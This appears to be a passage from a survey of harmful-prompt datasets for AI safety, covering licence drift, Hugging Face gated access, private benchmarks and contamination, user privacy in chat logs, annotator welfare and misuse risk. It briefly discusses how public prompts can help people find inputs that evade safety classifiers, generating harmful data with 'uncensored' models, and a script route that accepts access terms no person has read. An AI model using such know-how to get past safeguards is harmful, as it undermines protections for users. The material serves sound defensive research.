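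A model's declared licence rarely keeps the restrictive terms of the datasets used to train it. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, only 20.7% of links from a non-commercial dataset led to a model with a non-commercial licence, and the figure for share-alike datasets was 3.9%. *Don't Trust the Label*, by largely the same team, followed 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application. Permissive licences lasted to the end of the chain 95.1% of the time, while every category with stronger obligations did so less than 7% of the time.

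These audits compare licence labels, and a changed label is not necessarily a breach, since the law may not require a model to keep its data's licence. The audits are stronger evidence that nobody can infer a training set's terms from a classifier's licence. They also cover only part of the field, because only 7.1% of Hugging Face models declare their training data.

*Don't Trust the Label* also found that 62.3% of the chains included at least one item with no declared licence. A few popular datasets accounted for most of the cases in which a model gained a definite licence that its training data lacked, with the top tenth of unlicensed datasets producing 89.5% of them. If safety data follows the same pattern, clarifying the terms on a few widely reused prompt collections could help many later datasets.

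Looking for duplicates can reveal a lost licence. *DIPBox* (2026) found identical brain scans in Hugging Face datasets with different licences. But duplicates alone don't show who copied whom, and in one case the dataset with the stricter licence was the later upload. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) examined copied code files whose origins were recorded incorrectly in a large training dataset. In its two samples, 27% and 37% of these files had a different licence from the one recorded.

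Builders of harmful-prompt datasets already compare prompts to remove near-duplicates, and they could use the same comparison to check licences. If a prompt from a permissively licensed source also appears in a non-commercial one, the builder can look up which came first. This is much easier if each record keeps the prompt's original source, the version and download date, and the licence in force at the time.

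## How gated access works and what it achieves

Anyone can download an ungated dataset without reading its licence. A gate makes people request access first and usually accept some terms.

Researchers have a professional reason to gate their datasets. A checklist for machine-learning papers, reproduced in *AuditRepairBench* (2026), includes a question about safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Usage guidelines and access restrictions are among its examples, and only a good-faith effort is expected. A gate is an easy way to address the question, so having one doesn't show that a dataset's owner expected it to stop anybody.

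### Passing through a Hugging Face gate

Hugging Face's *Gated datasets* explains how gates work on the site that hosts many harmful-prompt datasets. An applicant goes through four steps:

1. Log in to a Hugging Face account and open the dataset's page in a browser.
2. Fill in the form and click to agree. This gives the owner the applicant's username and email address, along with the answers to any extra questions.
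3. Wait, if the owner approves requests by hand. Under automatic approval, which is the default, access is immediate.
4. Download the files in the browser, or with a script that supplies an access token, a code that identifies the account.

Before approval, people can see that the material exists but can't open it. For example, visitors to the WildGuard classifier's page can list the files but not download them.

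The dataset owner chooses the form's fields, which can include text boxes, checkboxes, dates, menus and a list of countries. Hugging Face's sample form has fields for company name, country and intended use, and a checkbox for agreeing to non-commercial use only. Under automatic approval, everyone who completes the form gets access, whatever they wrote.

Under manual approval, new requests go into a pending list, where the owner can accept or reject each one. A rejected user can't apply for that dataset again. Owners who need more thorough checks can do them outside Hugging Face, ask for each person's Hugging Face username, and have a script approve the accounts that pass. Hugging Face's *Gated models*, which describes almost the same process for models, gives the example of Meta's first Llama 2 release, for which users had to request access on Meta's own website.

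Approval always goes to an individual rather than an organisation, so every member of a lab who wants the files has to apply. Organisations with an enterprise subscription can put several repositories behind one gate, so that a single request covers them all, according to Hugging Face's instructions for collections. Each person then fills in fewer forms but still has to apply individually.

The dataset's owner can block any user at any time without notice, even one approved automatically. Blocking prevents further downloads, but the user keeps any files already saved.

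Some owners try to control downloaded copies by contract. In *Dataset Card for SORRY-Bench Dataset (2025/03)*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2025) bar users from passing the data to anyone else. The team can end the agreement at any time, for any reason or none, and users must then destroy their copies. It can also demand deletion without ending the agreement, and users must confirm in writing, if asked, that they have complied. But the team can't inspect a user's computer, so it has to rely on the user's honesty or fear of legal action.

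*sharetrawl*, a collection of 244,484 publicly shared chatbot conversations, requires users to delete individual conversations when the maintainers notify them that those conversations have been removed. The maintainers need a way to contact users to do this, and gated access gives them each user's email address.

### What real gates ask for

Access requirements vary widely. ToxicChat comes from Lin and colleagues and MSafeTemp from Neuwinger and colleagues, and Ai2 gates the WildGuard classifier. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers 200 harmful questions for testing attacks on chatbots. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (Young and Moody, 2026) describes a collection of 1,554 requests for harmful software. The *Dataset Access Request* form is a clear example of manual approval, although its dataset is unrelated to harmful prompts.

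| Material | What the applicant provides | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Name, affiliation, location, email address and intended use, plus four ticked boxes | Nobody (automatic) |
| GuidedBench | A brief statement of planned use | Not stated on the form |
| ToxicChat | A request form, as planned in 2023 | Not stated in the plan |
| MSafeTemp | Acceptance of a content warning | Nobody |
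| Malicious-code prompts | A request showing that the applicant is a "bona fide" researcher | The owners, under their published plan |
| *Dataset Access Request* | An email application, then a request on Hugging Face | The owners, by hand |

WildGuard's form requires the most detail, but it checks only that every field is filled in. Applicants must tick one box to certify that their information is true and another to commit to using the classifier "for research purposes". The second commitment is awkward for a company because the Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use.

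Applicants for GuidedBench have to provide less information, but its contents may be more sensitive than a list of questions because each question comes with a description of what a successful answer should contain. Huang, Wang and colleagues say they ask about planned use to manage access responsibly. However, they release the dataset under CC BY 4.0, so anyone who obtains it can republish it with credit and without requiring others to fill in a form.

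Lin and colleagues considered two risks of releasing ToxicChat. Someone could train a toxic model on the data, or study it to find prompts that get past classifiers trained on it. They concluded that the need for better safety tools outweighed these risks, partly because several popular chatbots had no safety measures or relied on filters that performed badly in the paper's tests. They described the request form for the dataset as an additional safeguard, so their case for release didn't depend on it.

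MSafeTemp's warning covers a large release that includes harmful prompts, templates for disguising them, harmless counterparts and refusals. A warning helps people avoid coming across this material by accident, but it doesn't stop non-researchers who want the data from getting it.

Young and Moody plan the strictest conditions of the four harmful-prompt datasets in the table. They would approve researchers working on refusal tests, safety training, interpretability and related defensive uses. They would give the maintainers of their four source benchmarks 14 days to review the release before opening access, and they promise to remove a source's prompts within 30 days if its authors ask. But all four benchmarks are already public, and the team openly releases its labels and the code that combines the benchmarks. A rejected applicant could therefore probably rebuild most of the collection,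 so the gate mainly restricts access to a ready-made copy.

The email application in *Dataset Access Request* lets the owners assess applicants before approving their accounts. The owners can ask a follow-up question or check whether an applicant's stated affiliation is plausible. Each application takes time to review, and the process works only as long as somebody reads the mailbox.

### Which purposes a gate can serve

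Gated access is most useful for recording who has the data. A dataset owner can download a report with each applicant's username, full name, email address, request status and time of request. Even if approval is automatic, the owner can therefore email users about corrected labels or a conversation they need to delete. However, applicants may give false names, and the owner can't tell from the report who leaked a copy if every user received identical files.

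A gate can also record that a user accepted the terms, which makes it harder for them to claim ignorance later. People who receive a copy from someone else don't pass through the gate, so an owner who wants the terms to follow the data also has to restrict redistribution. The agreement that SORRY-Bench users accept forbids transfers and requires deletion, while the permissive licences on GuidedBench and MSafeTemp allow redistribution.

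Deterring misuse is much harder. A form may put off people who are only curious or don't want to give their email address. Someone more determined can invent a research project, and an automatic gate will accept it. A human reviewer might notice an implausible story but can't easily verify the intentions behind a plausible one.

Leaks also become more likely as more people gain access. Suppose that each approved user has a 1% chance of posting the files publicly, independently of the others. With *n* users, the chance of at least one public copy is:

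1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each user independently has a 1% chance of leaking a gated dataset, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with 20 users and 87% with 200. The 1% rate is invented, but at any fixed rate the risk grows with the number of users. A dataset that hundreds of researchers use is therefore likely to leak, even if the owner screens applicants well.

Gates partly protect against contamination, which occurs when a model trains on prompts later used to test it. An ordinary web crawler, a program that collects pages automatically, doesn't log in and accept terms, so it should miss the gated files. It can still collect any ungated copy, including prompts in a paper's appendix.

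Terms of use can ask people to help prevent this. The University of Bamberg's *Donate or Create Dataset Request*, which covers other kinds of research data, forbids users from uploading the data to any website and asks them to avoid exposing it to closed models such as ChatGPT and Claude. The upload ban would suit a harmful-prompt dataset, but avoiding closed models would make the dataset hard to use, because researchers have to send ChatGPT a prompt to test whether it refuses.

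### Keeping the test items private

An owner worried mainly about contamination can withhold the prompts altogether and publish only results. To see why this matters, let *r* be the share of new harmful requests that a model refuses, and *c* the share of test prompts that it has learned to refuse from its training data. Its score on the test will be:

*c* + (1 − *c*)*r*

If a model refuses 80% of new harmful requests but has learned to refuse 60% of the test prompts, it will score 92%. A reader would conclude that it answers 8% of harmful requests, when the real figure is 20%.

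Gray Swan, an AI security company, keeps the benchmark items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private "so they stay out of training data". It has published reports on 78 model releases and has 17 benchmarks, including tests of whether models help with chemical or biological weapons. It releases its charts and their data under CC BY 4.0, so others can reuse the results without seeing the prompts.

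Private test prompts can still reach a model's developer. If a model runs only on the developer's servers, the tester has to send the prompts there, and the developer could store them. The tester can reduce this risk by agreeing with the developer on how long the developer keeps the data, or by regularly replacing some of the prompts. The tester can run an open model on its own computers, so it doesn't have to send the prompts to the developer.

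The Safety Index that Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026 relies more on public material. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) says the index combines four public evaluations with one of the company's own, which tests whether models still refuse harmful requests when common adversarial techniques are used. Models score higher for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. Developers can train on the public evaluations, which could raise part of a model's score. The company's own evaluation can avoid this problem only while its prompts stay out of training data.

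An important advantage of public tests is that outsiders can find their mistakes. Neuwinger and colleagues checked OR-Bench, a public test of whether models refuse harmless requests, and their judging model classed about 20% of the sampled prompts as harmful. A chatbot that answered every prompt in OR-Bench would get the best possible score but would be too permissive by the judging model's standards. Artificial Analysis uses a version of OR-Bench in its index, and the 20% figure may not apply to that version.

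Nobody outside the company could make the same check on a private test. Readers have to trust that Gray Swan's prompts have sensible labels and don't repeat one another, and audits of well-known public datasets have found reason to doubt both in those datasets. The owner of a private test could let an independent auditor see the items, or publish a random sample and retire it from the test. Hand-picked examples would be less useful because they might be better than the rest.

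### How little evidence there is

There seem to be no published figures on how often owners of harmful-prompt datasets refuse requests, how long applicants wait or how many give up. Existing research describes gates more than their effects. Annotators for *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of models on Hugging Face, recorded whether users only had to share a username and email address to pass each gate or had to meet other requirements. These records can show how common each kind of gate is, but not whom it keeps out.

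Stated waiting times don't show how long applicants actually wait. Hugging Face's sample message for owners tells applicants that a decision may take two to three days. Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, which is for restricted keywords and sequences on a biology platform, allows up to 30 days.

Dataset owners could provide some of the missing evidence. The access report contains the status of every request, so counting refusals would take minutes. It records when each request was made but not when it was decided, so owners would have to log waiting times separately. People who open the form but don't submit it never appear in the report. Measuring these abandoned requests would require data on page visits or a survey of researchers.

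Download counts are weak evidence of what gating achieves. GuidedBench's page lists 17 downloads in the previous month and SORRY-Bench's lists 1,129, but the two datasets also differ in size, age and reputation. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which measures the use of open models, notes that bots, automated pipelines and repeated downloads inflate the counts. Counts can also understate use, because a company that downloads a model once and runs it from its own storage adds only one download, however many people use it. The same problems probably affect datasets.

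The number of ungated copies is also unclear, partly because mixed datasets make copies hard to recognise. SORRY-Bench contains rewritten prompts from older datasets, including ToxicChat. MSafeTemp's training prompts are adapted from WildGuardMix, which its makers planned to release only to people who accepted a terms-of-use agreement. People can now get close variants of those prompts by accepting a content warning. Researchers could look for more cases using the near-duplicate search that helps trace lost licences, then check whether each original was gated when the copy appeared.

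### Costs, and how owners can reduce them

Manual approval gives dataset owners power over who can do research. The phrase "bona fide researchers" leaves open whether a student, a journalist or an independent tester qualifies. A busy reviewer may look for a university email address, which is weak evidence of a person's intentions. Ai2 states in its guidelines that AI researchers may get broader access to some of its tools than the general public.

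There are good reasons to restrict access to some material, and published criteria make the restrictions fairer. An owner can accept a project plan or earlier work as evidence instead of requiring an affiliation. Location is a cruder test because it is judged by IP address. Hugging Face lets owners of gated models block users in the European Union this way, which could exclude a researcher visiting Paris for a week but admit a Paris resident whose connection appears to come from outside the EU.

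Gates also make results harder to reproduce. Somebody who wants to repeat an experiment years later needs the same prompts, but the owner may have withdrawn them, changed the access conditions or stopped answering requests. An agreement like SORRY-Bench's could require the original researchers to destroy the copy they need to check their own work.

A partly open release lets people without access to the full data check some of the work. *AuditRepairBench*, a collection of records from software agents, has an open "Lite" subset and reserves controlled access for the full records when needed. With the subset, outsiders can at least check that the code runs. For a prompt dataset, published checksums also let approved users confirm that they have the right version. Rejected applicants still cannot reproduce the full result.

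Gated access can also interrupt automated research pipelines. In *Access to gated repositories*, a Hugging Face forum thread, a user's script failed with a 403 (access refused) error. The user had logged in and supplied a token, but still had to accept the conditions in a browser. This takes a minute for one dataset, but a team of five that uses 20 separately gated datasets has to submit 100 requests before everyone can run the same code.

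A later post in the thread passes on a suggestion from Hugging Face's team to use an undocumented web address through which a script can request access. This saves work, but it also lets a program accept terms that no person has read, so dataset owners can't assume that an automatic gate secures informed agreement.

Owners also collect personal data through gates. In another thread, *Repos should not be allowed to require contact information*, a user objected that people have to give their names and email addresses to strangers without learning why. One reply compared this to signing a document and noted that users can choose an ungated model instead. But people who sign a document can usually find out what the other party will do with their details. The user's first proposal, a mandatory privacy notice, would solve much of the problem without removing gates. WildGuard's form already asks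 applicants to agree to Ai2's use of their information under its privacy policy.

The list of applicants for a harmful-prompt dataset can itself be sensitive. It names people who asked for material on weapons, malware or abuse, and a leaked copy might not include their reasons. If the dataset's owner never reads the answers to a question about intended use, it would be better not to ask it.

### Advice for applicants

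It is best for every team member to apply separately, as soon as a project seems likely to need the data. Hugging Face recommends completing the form as fully as possible to help the dataset's owner decide. This matters most under manual approval, because a rejected applicant cannot submit a second request. A good statement of use includes the project's name, the models it will test, where the team will store the prompts, and who will be able to read them.

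Checking the terms before accepting them shows whether they allow a planned use. The SORRY-Bench agreement, for example, bars transfers, so a team can't include its prompts in a published mixed dataset without separate permission. The agreement also requires anyone who accepts on behalf of an employer to have the authority to do so. Keeping a record of every copy, including backups, lets a team comply with a later deletion request.

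If the owner doesn't reply, a message on the repository's discussion page may help. A contributor to *Gated Repo Access* suggests this for a Meta model and explains that outsiders can do little, since approval is between the applicant and the owner. If a script still fails after approval, the access token may lack permission for that repository. A reply in *Access issues for gated repos* recommends checking the token's settings and that the script supplies the token.

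### Advice for owners

The right kind of gate depends on its purpose. Automatic approval is enough for keeping a contact list and recording that people accepted the terms. Manual approval makes sense only if the owner has criteria for refusing people and enough time to apply them. It is hard to justify for prompts that anyone can download elsewhere, but much easier for private or newly written material that could cause serious harm. If the main concern is contamination of a test, withholding the test items makes more sense.

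Different parts of a release can have different access rules. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) describes an open release of code and evaluation tools, with gated access to jailbreak templates and raw web captures that people could abuse. The team withholds such material altogether when it judges that the risk outweighs the benefit. The licence on each part should match its access rules, so if users may not pass the prompts on, the licence should not allow them to.

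The owner should publish the approval criteria and a realistic waiting time, and arrange for a backup reviewer to handle requests when the usual one is away. For datasets that belong to an organisation, Hugging Face notifies the first five administrators by default, so the owner should check that at least one of them reads the messages. The repository has to stay public, because gated-access approval doesn't let users open a private one.

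Owners should use rejection sparingly. For a temporary problem, such as a missing affiliation, it is better to cancel the user's approval, which moves them back to the pending list. An owner who rejects a request for a gated model through Hugging Face's API can give the applicant a reason of up to 200 characters. Once a year, owners could publish the number of requests, approvals and rejections, without names, and the typical waiting time.

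## Consent, annotators' exposure and the risk of misuse

Gated access controls who can download a dataset, but only after its makers have collected users' prompts and, in many cases, asked annotators to read the worst of them. Most of the evidence about how the makers treated these users and annotators comes from ethics statements, the short sections in which researchers describe their precautions. These statements record what the researchers intended but seldom include measurements of whether the precautions worked. Later studies of the released data and surveys of annotators are better evidence of that.

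### What users agreed to

| Dataset | How users agreed | What the makers tried to remove | What can still connect a conversation to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | A notice on the chatbot's website | Personal details found by hand | The text |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Acceptance of the website's terms of use | Personal details | The text |
| WildChat | An agreement, then a second question about publication | Personal details found by software | The text, a hashed IP address, the user's state and browser details |
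| *sharetrawl* | No agreement to join the dataset, but users had created public links | Child-safety material | The text, the link and sometimes the post in which it appeared |

ToxicChat's prompts come from the Vicuna demo, which did not identify its users. Lin and colleagues quote the demo's notice as saying that the service collected dialogue data and "reserves the right to distribute it" under a Creative Commons Attribution licence. The notice told users that others might see their prompts, but it did not ask for separate consent to publication.

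Lin and colleagues expected some prompts to contain personal details, so they annotated the prompts themselves instead of exposing them to a large number of crowdworkers. They did send the prompts to two outside moderation services, which they considered benign. They also removed the personal details they could identify. A manual search is complete only if someone reads every prompt, including those the team avoided labelling by using a toxicity scorer. The ethics statement doesn't estimate how many details the search missed.

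WildChat has the clearest consent procedure of the four. Zhao and colleagues offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without an account. The first screen covered data collection, research and product development, sharing with third parties, and storage for as long as necessary. A second message asked users to confirm "that my data may be published or shared", and anyone who declined could not use the chatbot. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that some users may have had low incomes or lived in countries that ban ChatGPT, and such people had more to lose by refusing.

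Zheng and colleagues relied on their website's terms of use for consent to LMSYS-Chat-1M. They report making their "best efforts" to remove conversations with personal information. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) notes that each record also has a flag for redacted personal data. Zheng and colleagues kept unsafe conversations so that researchers could study them.

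The people in *sharetrawl* made their conversations public, but not for research. Someone who posts a link in a forum to get help with a program may not expect a researcher to copy the whole chat into a dataset. The maintainers forbid attempts to identify anyone, but many records include the exact post or archived page where the maintainers found the link, which could lead straight to the user's public account.

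### Personal details that remained

Zhao and colleagues tried to remove personal information from WildChat using Microsoft's Presidio, name-recognition software and their own rules. For *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) then ran a different commercial detector on 5,000 of the cleaned English conversations, one per hashed IP address. It found some kind of personal information in over 70% of queries. GPT-4 also found sensitive topics that such detectors don't look for, including drug use and sexual preferences, in almost 15%.

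The 70% figure overstates the privacy problem, because most of it comes from names of people and organisations, and many of the people are characters in stories. The detector also mistook some code for web addresses. Email and street addresses were much rarer, but when Mireshghallah and colleagues checked them by hand, almost all were correctly labelled and many belonged to real people. One conversation contained a real passport number. Personal information also appeared where users might not realise they were disclosing it, such as in 48% of translation requests.

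A later version of the dataset, *WildChat-4.8M-Full* (2025), describes an added scan for working passwords and access keys, which addresses part of this. Mireshghallah and colleagues had found many such keys, which their detector had mislabelled as bank account numbers.

Zhao and colleagues state that tracing a conversation to an individual is "not feasible", because they release only hashed IP addresses and locations no finer than a state. A hash replaces each address with a code that is always the same for that address. They don't say whether the hashes include a secret value. Without one, the protection is weak, because a computer can hash all of the roughly 4.3 billion addresses in IPv4, the older and still common format, and look for matches.

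Even a secure hash lets people group conversations from the same address, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. *WildVis* (2024), a public search tool for chat datasets, allows anyone to do this by clicking on the hash. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used the hashes and locations to follow likely users over time. Its cleaned data had 2,522,330 conversations from 1,830,631 hashed addresses, or about 1.4 each. Grouping therefore reveals little about most users but can reveal a lot about heavy ones. The paper treats its results for individual users with caution because a user's address can change, or several people can share one.

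Writing style may be another way to link a user's conversations. *PromptPrint* (2026) took 20 prompts from each of 1,034 WildChat users to test whether prompts can work as a behavioural fingerprint. It claims exemption from ethics review because the data is public and anonymised. That reasoning is awkward because the study tests whether prompts can identify the people who wrote them.

Removing users' statements about themselves from chat logs doesn't prevent others from inferring the same facts. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages that stated the user's age, gender or similar facts and used a language model to infer these from the rest. The model scored an F1 of 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for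 age bracket. It misclassified half of the women as men and placed nobody aged 45 or over in the correct age bracket, so such inferences would expose some users and misdescribe others. Harmful-prompt datasets usually hold one prompt per person, which gives a model far less information than a complete history, so the study is more relevant to WildChat's heavy users.

Where the EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. WildChat's users agreed with two clicks, but to have a conversation deleted, they must find it among millions of others and send the maintainer its hash or identifier. People whose conversations are in *sharetrawl* can request removal of a conversation by posting its link on the dataset's public discussion page, which draws attention to it. The maintainers then delete it at the next weekly release, including from earlier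 versions. Neither procedure removes copies of the prompts already in the mixed datasets.

### What exposure does to annotators

The most informative figures come from *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), which surveyed people while they were rating toxic text. The survey appeared after their first 100 annotations and then roughly every two and three quarter hours. It asked how the work affected their well-being compared with similar tasks without toxic language:

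| Negative effect compared with similar tasks | Share of annotators |
|---|---|
| Much more | 30.2% |
| A bit more | 32.1% |
| About the same | 26.4% |
| Less | 11.3% |

The table uses each annotator's most negative answer, so 62% felt worse at least once, but not necessarily throughout. The annotators were also comparing the task with others from memory, and the survey can't show whether the effect lasted after they stopped.

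*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) seems more reassuring, but few raters in its pilots reported seeing harmful language. The pilots had 20 and 100 raters, who tried to provoke a chatbot into breaking its rules. Seven said the work affected them less than similar tasks, seven said about the same, and nobody said more. All the others said they had not seen any harmful language, so the pilots provide little evidence of how it affects raters who do. The team continued to monitor well-being during the main study, which was sensible given how few people in the pilots had been exposed.

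Research on longer exposure is scarce. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) found no earlier study of how frequent exposure to hate speech affects annotators. *AURA* (2024), which examines the well-being of people who label and test AI data, still described the evidence from professional settings as limited. Researchers had been drawing on studies of journalists, emergency dispatchers and detectives instead.

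The 2021 paper also mentions a lawsuit in which Microsoft employees alleged that repeated exposure to traumatic material at work, including child sexual abuse images, had given them post-traumatic stress disorder. These employees were not labelling text prompts. Their allegations are a reason to take the risk seriously, but don't show how common such harm is among annotators.

Several teams have tried to reduce annotators' exposure to harmful content. *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024), a survey and practical guide, recommends explaining the purpose of the work, limiting it to three hours a day, taking regular breaks and holding meetings where people can raise problems. It states that such steps are enough to protect annotators' mental health. The steps are inexpensive and reasonable, but that claim is too strong, because the guide bases its advice on an earlier recommendation and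 cites no comparison of annotators with and without these protections.

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) limited raters' exposure by ensuring that no more than 30% of the comments each rater saw had a Perspective API toxicity score above 0.6. This kind of limit depends on how well the scorer detects toxicity, and Perspective API is poorly suited to chatbot prompts. At a threshold of 0.7, it caught only 2.7% of the toxic prompts in Lin and colleagues' test, so a batch of prompts with low scores could still be full of toxic requests.

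Another option is to soften the text. *HateBuffer* (2025) hides or rewords offensive parts of a comment and lets moderators reveal the original. In its user study, moderators who could use the rewording and reveal features found slightly more of the hate speech. Participants didn't report better mood or less fatigue than a control group, although some said in interviews that the tool had helped. Softened text would also be hard to use for harmful prompts, because their labels often depend on the exact wording.

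Lin and colleagues had the researchers themselves do the annotation, which ensured that the annotators knew what the project was for. The annotators received a warning and agreed verbally before starting. But a junior researcher may find it harder than a contractor to turn down a task from a supervisor, and the ethics statement doesn't describe any support for the four annotators.

### When language models write or label the data

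Automatic labelling is the most direct way to reduce people's exposure to abusive prompts. For GuardZoo, people labelled only the 12,327 samples on which three models' labels differed. Mo and colleagues report a core team of 20 to 30 long-term annotators, or roughly 410 to 620 samples each if they shared the work equally. They also report above-average pay and mention "annotator wellbeing considerations", but they give no survey results, so the effect of the reduced volume on the annotators is unknown.

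Models can also write harmful prompts, but many refuse. Neuwinger and colleagues found that even a request to translate a harmful prompt is likely to fail. They therefore built MSafeTemp from templates with placeholders, so that the model mostly worked with harmless text.

For *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) converted each of 1,000 cases from WildGuard, Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails and ToxicChat into several formats, including long conversations and records of AI agents using tools. To avoid refusals, they used an "uncensored" model, one that answers requests most chatbots would decline. In their ethics statement, they disclose this, warn that the resulting data contains harmful instructions, and recommend clear documentation, warnings and access controls where needed.

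That disclosure helps anyone deciding how to store the data. An ordinary model's refusals limit what ends up in a synthetic dataset, so a team that removes them has to substitute its own checks. The method also creates new harmful text, whereas publishing a real conversation only spreads text that already exists.

People still have to read harmful prompts to check the models' work. Neuwinger and colleagues asked safety experts in 11 languages for 600 judgments on a dataset of about two million prompts. The experts agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the benign ones, explaining that some prompts labeled benign could be harmful in a particular context. Without this small amount of human exposure, users of the dataset would have had little warning that a classifier trained on it might learn to pass prompts that people consider harmful.

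### Does a question without an answer help anyone?

The usual argument for publishing harmful prompts is that a question gives very little help to someone who wants to do harm. Someone who wants to read a flatmate's letters can already ask how, and learns nothing from finding the same question in a dataset. A chatbot might answer it, but the open models that Mishra and colleagues tested seldom wrote anything harmful.

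This argument is convincing for short, general requests, which make up much of AdvBench and similar datasets. It is weaker for prompts by experts, because a detailed question itself contains information. Someone who reads a question about how to open one particular kind of seal without tearing it learns that this seal is the one worth trying. A specialist's question can also reveal which step of a process is difficult, which approach has already failed or which detail matters most. More realistic tests of expert misuse are therefore more likely to reveal such information.

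Stored responses are a separate problem because they may include the harmful content itself. Half of the responses in WildGuardMix's synthetic pairs comply with the request. LMSYS-Chat-1M has 54,427 conversations with at least one flagged message, and Zheng and colleagues expect the true number of harmful conversations to be higher because the moderation tool misses many. Most of the flags are for sexual content or harassment. Such text can hurt or offend people whether or not it is accurate, while instructions for a crime are dangerous mainly if they work. A wrong answer about a weapon may therefore be less dangerous than it looks, but checking whether it is wrong would require the expertise that the dataset's makers are trying not to spread.

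Public prompts can also help people test or weaken safeguards, a risk that Pham and colleagues acknowledge for guard classifiers in general.

Neuwinger and colleagues state that none of the prompts shown in their paper "carries operational uplift", meaning practical help with causing harm. This statement covers only the few examples printed in the paper, not the whole dataset. They also pair harmful prompts with safe responses, which is a stronger precaution because it keeps harmful responses out of the release. That wouldn't work for a dataset used to train a classifier that judges responses, because the classifier must be trained on harmful ones.

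These statements are arguments about what could happen, and none includes a measurement of how much a dataset helps anyone. A useful study could give specialists the prompts without the responses and ask what a newcomer would learn from them. Until someone does this, it makes sense to decide separately whether to release general prompts, expert prompts and responses. Public release is easiest to justify for the general prompts.

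### Categories that datasets leave out

Even datasets meant to include harmful content exclude some material. The maintainers of *WildChat-4.8M-Full* removed the 60,854 conversations (1.3% of 4,804,190) that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged as sexual content involving minors. *sharetrawl* runs an automatic child-safety screen before every release and withholds a conversation if the screening model refuses to judge it or the check doesn't finish. Its label file gives the category and score of withheld conversations but omits the links, so researchers can count them but not read them.

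The law is one reason for these removals. US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess child sexual abuse images, with no general exception for research or AI testing. The offence doesn't cover written prompts, although obscenity law can apply to text. But sending such a prompt to an image generator could produce an illegal image. Canada's Criminal Code also covers some written material, with a defence for legitimate purposes such as science. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised AI developers and child-protection organisations test whether models can produce such images. Anyone planning a test needs legal advice on the current law in their country.

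Detailed biological questions are more a security problem than a legal one, and they are omitted for the same reason as other expert prompts. WMDP, a 2024 benchmark of knowledge relevant to weapons, contains multiple-choice questions that were released after its developers filtered out sensitive information. However, ClearHarm includes general requests about biological weapons, and *sharetrawl* has 326 conversations flagged for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear content.

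Leaving a category out makes classifiers worse at recognising it and harder to test. GuardZoo, for example, has 70 samples that concern child abuse alone, so a 20% test portion would contain only about 14 of them. If a classifier caught 12 of the 14, its recall would be 86%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 60% to 96%, so a developer could hardly tell a good classifier from a mediocre one. The gap matters because this category is common in real traffic, as the study of harmful prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M found.

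Automatic removal can also introduce wrong labels. If the moderation tool misses a conversation about child abuse, the conversation stays in WildChat and is labelled non-toxic unless that tool flags it for another reason or a second tool, Detoxify, flags it. A classifier trained on those labels would have no examples of the cases the first tool caught, and could learn to treat the ones it missed as acceptable.

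If sensitive biology prompts are withheld, classifiers are likely to be trained only on obvious requests. Such a classifier could miss a specialist's harmful question that doesn't mention a weapon, and block a student's harmless question that names a dangerous microbe. Dataset makers can reduce wrongful blocking by publishing harmless biology questions, which carry little risk. To measure how often classifiers miss harmful questions, an organisation with permission to hold the sensitive prompts could run other people's classifiers on them and publish only the recall and the number of prompts tested.
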